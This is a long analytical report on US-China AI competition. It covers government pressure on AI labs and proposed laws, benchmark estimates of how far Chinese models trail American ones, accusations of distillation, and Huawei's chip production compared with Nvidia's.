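In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", according to a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company would publish its methods.

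How much the government asked of them is in dispute. The New York Times, as summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team in contact with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes a request to pause, adding that officials feared China might steal the work and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. The NSA responded on 8 December that it was not slowing AI, as Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

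VandeHei claims more broadly that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, the United States already has a form of pre-release approval that no legislature has voted for. But VandeHei doesn't name the models or the sources. The companies also had good reasons of their own to keep a way of attacking encryption secret, so their silence about their methods doesn't prove they were pressured.

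### Law, proposals and pressure

Very little of this binds an AI company by law. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it. In January 2025 Trump cancelled Joe Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results. Genesis rests on an executive order and voluntary agreements with companies, and the Intel stake rests on a contract. An order Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release but doesn't require them to.

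Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three was law in early December. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, cited in the Cairo Review, mentions "potential nationalization" as a possible response to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

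Informal pressure has so far had more effect than legislation. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access to their models, although the June order describes this as voluntary. Government pressure also led to temporary restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in mid-2026. The government believed users could get round the model's safeguards, but Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify the restrictions. The Cairo Review could not establish who had the authority to decide, and describes officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies improvising a procedure.

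### From a contract to nationalization

The Cairo Review argues that the word "nationalization" obscures the important questions, such as who holds a model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. A government can gain power over all of these without buying any shares. The essay describes three stages between an ordinary commercial relationship and a takeover.

| Degree of control | What the government can do | United States | China |
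|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Buy access on agreed terms | Pentagon agreements of July 2025 | Police and cloud-computing contracts |
| Visibility | See test results and examine models | Voluntary access before release | Compulsory registration of algorithms |
| Conditional permission | Delay or limit a model's training, release or use | Fable 5 restriction; bills in Congress | Official clearance for public chatbots |
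| Operational integration | Run classified versions and claim computing capacity first | Commercial models in classified systems | Projects with state companies and state computing centres |
| Nationalization | Own or run the lab | None | None |

Governments do not have to go through these stages in order. The Pentagon was using Claude on classified systems well before the US government had any settled procedure for holding back a release.

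According to the essay, the United States will consider a takeover only if milder controls fail or a crisis occurs. Four developments would push Washington closer to one: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a breakthrough that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a lab, and a sudden Chinese advance. The cryptography discoveries a few months later came close to the first of these. The government responded with consultation and, reportedly, a request, which fits the essay's forecast of indirect control. Military dependence looks less likely to lead to a takeover, because the Pentagon found another supplier when it fell out with Anthropic.

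Beijing has even less need to seize a lab, since it can already influence one through licences, computing power and state customers. A takeover might also drive away the researchers who make the lab valuable. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, or in a crisis over Taiwan, but even then it would probably start by tightening licensing. The Cairo Review describes China as further from formal nationalization than many Americans assume, but closer than the United States to steering its labs in practice.

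### Who chooses, who pays and who can refuse

The Chinese and American systems are most alike in how they choose projects. Officials in both countries list priorities, but companies decide which frontier models to build and how to design them. DeepSeek, for example, began with a hedge fund's money. Genesis sets goals for scientists, but its $293 million funding call is less than 0.05% of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

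The United States and China differ in who bears the losses when an AI company fails, though the difference is shrinking. If an American lab fails, private investors bear nearly all the loss. In China, local governments and state funds share more of the risk, but the state's failures can also hurt private shareholders. SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, has lost money since 2019, and Cheng and Lim link a 10.6% fall in its revenue in 2023 partly to unpaid public contracts. The US government now owns part of Intel, so taxpayers share the risk there too. If Intel struggles again, officials may begin to give it a soft budget constraint by rescuing it again rather than admitting a loss.

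The convergence argument is least convincing on the right to refuse. Cheng and Lim show that Chinese companies can lobby officials, choose between cities and take advantage of vague rules, but all of this happens before the state has decided. They describe no company that defied a firm decision from Beijing and won.

Private ownership did not protect TAL Education, one of Cheng and Lim's champions, from the state. When the science ministry put the company in charge of AI for schools in 2019, the state owned none of its shares, so it was entirely private on Cheng and Lim's measure of ownership. Two years later, the ban on for-profit tutoring outlawed TAL's main business. The company's shares lost about 70% of their value in one day, and it closed that business by the end of the year.

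Anthropic refused the Pentagon, sued and won in one of two courts. That is a real difference from China and Russia, but informal pressure could erode it. A company that has quietly agreed to a request has little to sue over, because there is no order for a court to strike down. It may also not want to sue if the same officials award contracts, approve exports and can delay its next model. If the bills in Congress set out written standards and a right of appeal, they could therefore leave companies with more legal protection even as they give the government more power.

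### What convergence does to the comparison

If the US and China both mix private development with state influence, it makes more sense to ask what effect each kind of state involvement has than which system produced the better model. Subsidised computing power might help a developer, for example, while the threat of an arbitrary ban discourages its investors. China has both, so its overall results can't show the effect of either one alone. Russia fits the convergence argument less well, because the state owns a majority of one of its two main developers.

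Convergence also means the United States could lose some of its advantage through its own decisions. The Cairo Review warns that foreign customers may turn to Chinese open-weight models if Washington can restrict American ones without explanation. American investors would face a milder version of the uncertainty that critics say holds back Chinese and Russian companies.

The original question still applies because the United States and China have different chips, capital and courts, and their AI models still compete. Even if the two governments adopted identical AI policies, Chinese developers would have less computing power, and one side's models could remain months behind the other's.

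## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates from 2026 put China's best AI models about two to ten months behind America's. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the gap. They can compare scores on one date, count how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score, or use private or specialised tests. China usually looks closest in same-date comparisons and furthest behind on private tests.

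### How a 3% gap can hide a long delay

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compares models' scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (ciw.news, 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview at 1,464. DeepSeek's R1 had briefly narrowed the gap to 0.4% in February 2025.

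The gap in points is more informative than the percentage, which means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would cut the percentage gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. On a scale like Arena's, which comes from chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters should prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

Neither figure shows how long the follower will take to catch up. Suppose the best American model scores 90 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 87.3, which is 3% lower. If the American record has been rising by 0.3 points a month, because only the hardest questions remain, an American model passed 87.3 nine months ago. If the record has been rising by 2.7 points a month, an American model passed it one month ago. The delay is the difference in score divided by the monthly gain, so on a nearly solved test, a follower can be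 many months behind and still score close to the leader.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 97%, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Overall, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 trailed the frontier by about eight months.

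### Counting the months

To reach that estimate, CAISI combined 16 benchmarks using a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results, assuming that:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rates models on a scale where a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty will solve it half the time. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

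Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a shorter lag with a simpler method. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a closed model first matched its score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind.

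Even that figure depends on which date is used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level, and published the model's parameters on 4 November, which makes the lag 64 days. The lag then grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

On the day it went on sale, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro looked even closer to the American models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index. That made it second in the world on that index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53.

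Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons give similar results because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. Some Chinese companies also keep models closed, so a comparison limited to open weights could overstate China's lag. Leaving out the closed Chinese models probably made little difference in spring 2026, because Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower than Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 in data from Epoch AI (2026).

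### One model, five answers

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models vary with the tests used. According to CAISI, the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish put the model level with American models about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, gives nearly the same lag. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model on hacking and found a longer lag.

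| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek published | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Long attack on a simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| US government's 16 benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

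Chinese models trail American ones least on well-known public tests and most on tests with long tasks or some secret questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Developers can train for a public test on purpose, or its questions can end up in their training data by accident. This can happen with American models too, so the pattern suggests that Chinese developers gain more from it.

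CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its findings on hacking also agree with those of Britain's AISI. In July both institutes found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, although on longer attacks AISI found that it matched only a model nearly seven months older.

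Developers' own claims need more caution. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. CAISI put GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. That difference is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and any of the American models on the same problems, so these mathematics tests can no longer rank the leading models reliably.

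### Hacking and other specialised skills

Moonshot's Kimi K3 compared better with American models in a popularity ranking than in specialised cyber tests. At its July launch, K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. When asked to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best American models gained the most serious kind of control in about 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

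The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results may overstate what an ordinary customer can get from those models. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which few models from any country had done.

In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of partly assembled furniture, though that test used only 60 photographs.

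K3.1 Pro has since done better, performing comparably on three new simulated networks to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, about four months before Moonshot released its model (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 8 December 2026). AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, when it estimated four to seven months. The gap in general ability may be smaller, because Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing its parameters (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

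A model several months behind can still do damage. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Many leaders, a steady lag

Chinese models' lag on broad public indexes has hardly changed in a year. Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026, and Raschka's December figure is also three months. Over the same period, the best Chinese model came from ByteDance, Moonshot or Z.ai, depending on the date and the test. China's many AI developers have kept it close to the frontier as the leading Chinese company changed, but they have not yet caught up.

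Individual models drop down the rankings quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September, newer models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed it down to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Longer trends are harder to establish because tests stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the history into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each. China has clearly gained since 2024, when *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 almost ten months behind. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which Raschka puts only 130 days behind. The lag is a poor basis for forecasts because it can more than halve with one release.

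### Models that American companies hold back

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have finished but not released. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai, warned at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the American lead might be growing, since US companies keep many of their models private. Tang had little to gain from saying so, since Z.ai sells one of the Chinese models that the public comparisons make look stronger.

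Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, but CAISI was able to test it. The model scored 57% on the browser-attack test, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. The American lead over GLM-5.2 on this test was about 19 percentage points counting only models on general sale, and 36 points including Mythos Preview.

American and Chinese companies both hold back finished models, so the gap between their public models differs from the real gap by however much longer American companies wait. For example, if American companies keep a finished model private for five months and Chinese companies for one, a three-month gap between public models means a real gap of seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they wait. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find weaknesses in encryption, which shows that such models exist and can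 do important work, but not how far ahead they are.

An unreleased model earns little from customers and does nothing for American factories or hospitals. It can still help its developer, which matters a great deal if the gains from AI-accelerated research compound.

### Learning from American models

The other distortion is distillation, which may make Chinese developers look more capable than they would be on their own. A developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

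Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. Moonshot denies the accusation. Also in February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was getting around OpenAI's restrictions to collect its models' outputs. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

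Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

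If each of the 3.4 million exchanges contained 3,000 tokens, which is only a guess, Moonshot would have collected about 10 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens it used to train its 2025 model Kimi K2, so it can't have got most of its models' general knowledge this way. But developers use far less text in the last stages of training, when a model learns to work through difficult problems and use tools, and a few billion tokens of good examples could make a large difference there.

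Distillation might also help explain why Chinese models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones. A developer can ask an American model thousands of questions that resemble a public test, but can't easily do this for a test it has never seen. But training on public questions without distillation would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that distillation occurred.

A better test is how well Chinese developers do without access to stronger American models. American companies can partly restrict that access by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding a model's intermediate reasoning. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its next model, GLM-5.5, after such safeguards improved. If the safeguards caused the delay, Z.ai relied on American outputs more than its published scores suggest. But one late model is weak evidence. A chip shortage could also have caused the delay, and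 the November 2026 rule on overseas computing is another reason Chinese developers might fall behind schedule.

### Whether a copier can overtake

A developer that only copied American models would always be behind, because it would have to wait for a model's release before collecting its answers and training on them. If the American company tests its model privately for three months and the copying takes another three, the copier will be six months behind the best model in existence. Working faster would shorten only the copying time.

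All the leading Chinese developers do more than copy, though. Through reinforcement learning, a model can learn from its own results, such as a program that runs correctly, without imitating another model. According to Maier, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and credits the improvement to much more reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. This is Moonshot's own account, and a stronger model could have graded some of the results. Still, K3.1 Pro outscored three leading American models on one index when it went on sale, so a model can overtake some of those it may have learned from, at least briefly.

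Finding a new direction is harder than following one that others have shown to work. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable one about four months later. That was impressively fast, but DeepSeek already knew the approach worked. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, told the Beijing conference that Chinese developers were excellent at improving existing methods but lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". Yao nevertheless thought that the leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, as had happened with electric vehicles. Other speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in that time below 20%.

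Those odds predate Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, which might justify raising them somewhat. But open models still face what Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls "perpetual catch-up". The best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so each time open models can do one set of tasks, customers have a reason to pay for closed models that can do the next.

The next Chinese releases should show how much distillation has contributed. If American safeguards hold and new Chinese models still arrive about three months behind on public indexes, their developers never needed American outputs much. If the lag grows mainly at companies that relied on distillation, the safeguards are probably working. If it grows as much at other companies, a shortage of computing power is the more likely cause. For GLM-5.5, the PortBench score will be more informative than the mathematics scores.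 DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 came out two months apart and scored almost the same on PortBench, a little over half of GPT-5.5's score.

The strongest evidence that Chinese models had overtaken American ones would be a Chinese model that set a record on a private test of long tasks and kept it for several months while American companies released new models. Outsiders would also need some access to unreleased American models, as CAISI had to Mythos Preview.

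## Whether state support can make up for missing chips

Chinese developers blame much of their lag on a shortage of computing power. Liu reports in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team told the Beijing conference in January 2026 that American companies were putting massive computing power into next-generation research while "we are relatively stretched thin". State money can solve that problem when the only obstacle is price, but it helps much less when foreign governments forbid the sale of chips and Chinese factories can't make enough.

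### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs an AI chip and sends the design to a factory called a foundry. The foundry's lithography machines use light to print circuits on discs of silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. The foundry cuts each disc into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply the dies with data. A packaging plant joins dies and memory into a finished chip, and a data centre links thousands of these chips.

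Export controls now affect almost every step. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, is not allowed to make advanced chips for mainland Chinese companies. The US restricted sales to China of finished AI chips in October 2022 and of HBM in December 2024.

Huawei therefore depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which uses older lithography machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. SemiAnalysis took apart one of SMIC's recent chips and concluded that each further step adds cost and risk. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's on a similar process. If a silicon wafer costs the same to process, halving the share of working chips doubles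 the cost of each working chip.

The early controls had large gaps. The October 2022 rules banned chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 by blowing tiny fuses on finished chips, and could then legally sell it to China. The US government took a year to close the gap. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had also adapted to the rules.

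Chinese companies also stocked up on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), buying about 13 million stacks just before the memory controls took effect, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Huawei obtained roughly $500 million of silicon from TSMC by ordering through another company, Sophgo. These purchases fit the conclusion of RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that the controls impose costs on China but are not an absolute barrier.

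### What Beijing has paid for and ordered

China's main fund for the chip industry, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), opened in 2014, before the American controls, with about 139 billion yuan. It raised another 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, mostly from the finance ministry, state banks and state companies. The total, about $95 billion, is more than ten times the size of the national AI fund. But chip factories are extremely expensive, and TSMC alone invested about $41 billion in 2025.

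The Big Fund buys shares instead of giving grants. In 2020 it and a Shanghai government fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in the subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced production lines, which left SMIC owning about 39% of it. Because the state wanted the chips more than the profit, it could fund a factory that throws away half its output, which outside investors would have been unlikely to do.

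Huawei coordinates much of the rest. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Later that year, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cited a Financial Times report that Huawei was building three chip factories, which together would have more capacity than SMIC's comparable lines had at the time.

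Beijing has also steered customers to Huawei. In 2025 regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips Nvidia had designed for China, and Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes a home market "increasingly mandated to adopt local silicon". Local compute vouchers also encourage the use of Chinese chips.

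After President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, Beijing had still not officially allowed imports in early 2026, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received conditional permission to buy limited numbers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Liu that Beijing had to weigh its immediate need for chips against its aim of self-reliance. He said the Chinese chipmakers it wanted to protect "can't get the volume".

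### A quarter of the chips, a seventh of the performance

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of that volume in September 2026, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises the calculation. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the processing power of Nvidia's B300. By this calculation, Huawei's 2026 output would have about a twenty-eighth of the total processing power of Nvidia's.

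The full report reaches nearly the same result by converting every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, about 26 times as much, which Epoch rounds to 25. Even at the high end of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei would produce only 6% as much as Nvidia.

Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Epoch worked out how many chips each source of memory could supply. The right-hand column of the table below converts those numbers to H100 equivalents, using Epoch's performance figures of about half an H100 for the 950 and 0.76 for the older 910C.

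| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The column adds up to 862,000, close to Epoch's total. Foreign memory accounts for more than two-fifths of it, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling figures are highly speculative, as Epoch acknowledges, because they rest on unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

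The table also shows that Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is weaker than the older 910C. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites this decline, which appears in Huawei's own plans, as a sign of trouble at SMIC. Epoch's explanation is that many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 relies mainly on SMIC. Huawei shrank each die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

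Huawei does better on price. Epoch assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip buys about 3.4 times as much processing power but roughly the same memory speed. A determined government could pay the 3.4-fold premium for processing power, but it would still be limited by the number of chips that factories make.

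Epoch expects Huawei to fall further behind before it starts to catch up. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia's output approaches 100 million. Two years of expansion by Chinese memory makers would do little more than replace the foreign memory and slower substitutes that Huawei uses now. This forecast may be too pessimistic, since Huawei could keep using slower memory, though its published plans don't include that.

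### How Huawei plans to catch up

Huawei can make a chip more powerful without finer circuits by using larger dies or by putting more of them in one package. Larger dies waste more silicon. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch, 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre smartphone chip are good. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would be good. Designers can save some damaged dies by switching off the faulty parts, as Nvidia does, but larger dies still have much lower yields.

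Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer digits for each number, so a chip can do more calculations with the same silicon. AI models often work well despite the lost accuracy. Somala and Bye report that Huawei's latest plans rely partly on this method to raise performance sevenfold over two generations. Nvidia uses it too, and much of the B300's lead over Huawei's Ascend 950 comes from arithmetic with only four bits per number.

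Huawei's boldest plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of circuits on top of another. The head of its chip business, He Tingbo, said in May that the method would let Huawei make chips equivalent to 1.4-nanometre ones by 2031, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Nanometre labels are marketing names for generations of chips with increasingly dense circuits. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips in about 2028.

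Stacking suits China because its packaging companies are strong and export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding layers. Huawei reports that a partly folded smartphone chip fits 54% more circuitry into the same area and uses 41% less power. An AI chip is much larger and hotter. At the defect rates in Epoch's example, about half of two-layer stacks of the phone chip would work, but only 1 or 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

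Huawei can also link more chips together. Nvidia connects 72 at full speed in one rack, and on paper Huawei would need about 490 Ascend 950s to match a rack of 72 B300s. Huawei already sells systems of 384 chips and planned to ship one with 8,192 at the end of 2026. In a system that large, chips that are far apart communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones, so software has to keep related work on nearby chips. Epoch considers linking chips Huawei's strongest area but notes that the company has not published measurements of how well its largest systems perform.

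Nvidia is making all the same improvements, starting from circuits about twice as dense. In 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend, it expects to ship a chip called Feynman, which will reportedly stack two layers made on one of TSMC's newest processes. Huawei's chip for late 2028 should roughly match one that Nvidia released in late 2024. Epoch's four-year lag is the gap between those two dates, and it already assumes that Huawei meets its own schedule.

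### Counting chips by their cooling towers

Epoch has also checked this picture against what Huawei has built. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling equipment on the roofs because the chips were not visible. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling capacity shows roughly how much computing equipment a building can hold.

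Cottier and Bye left out one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The other four could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three were already operating, judging by signs such as water vapour above a tower and coloured smears in the images where fans were turning. They then assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before it opened. On that basis, they estimated that the buildings held 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

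The Horinger campus's true capacity could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but this uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with the United States. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times the central estimate for Horinger and eight times the top of the range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch's search found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

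DeepSeek may build a similar data centre, about the size of Horinger. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes a reported plan to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia, which would be half of all the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The Chinese state could try to offset the shortage by giving most of the country's chips to one developer. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power in a single project matters more than a country's total, and estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's supply while OpenAI had 5 to 10%. Pooling chips would help, but not enough, because even all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would give a developer less computing power than Colossus 2 has. Pooling would also leave other Chinese developers without those chips, and competition among developers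 is central to the case for the Chinese model.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also been able to use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported in October that China's remote access to foreign computing was equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is right, Chinese companies were renting more computing power abroad than Huawei would produce in the whole year.

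A month later BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, moved to stop this with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to use controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that has its headquarters or parent company in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American customers. The rule also makes it harder for foundries to accept advanced designs from companies that Washington has not approved, which should make schemes like the Sophgo orders riskier.

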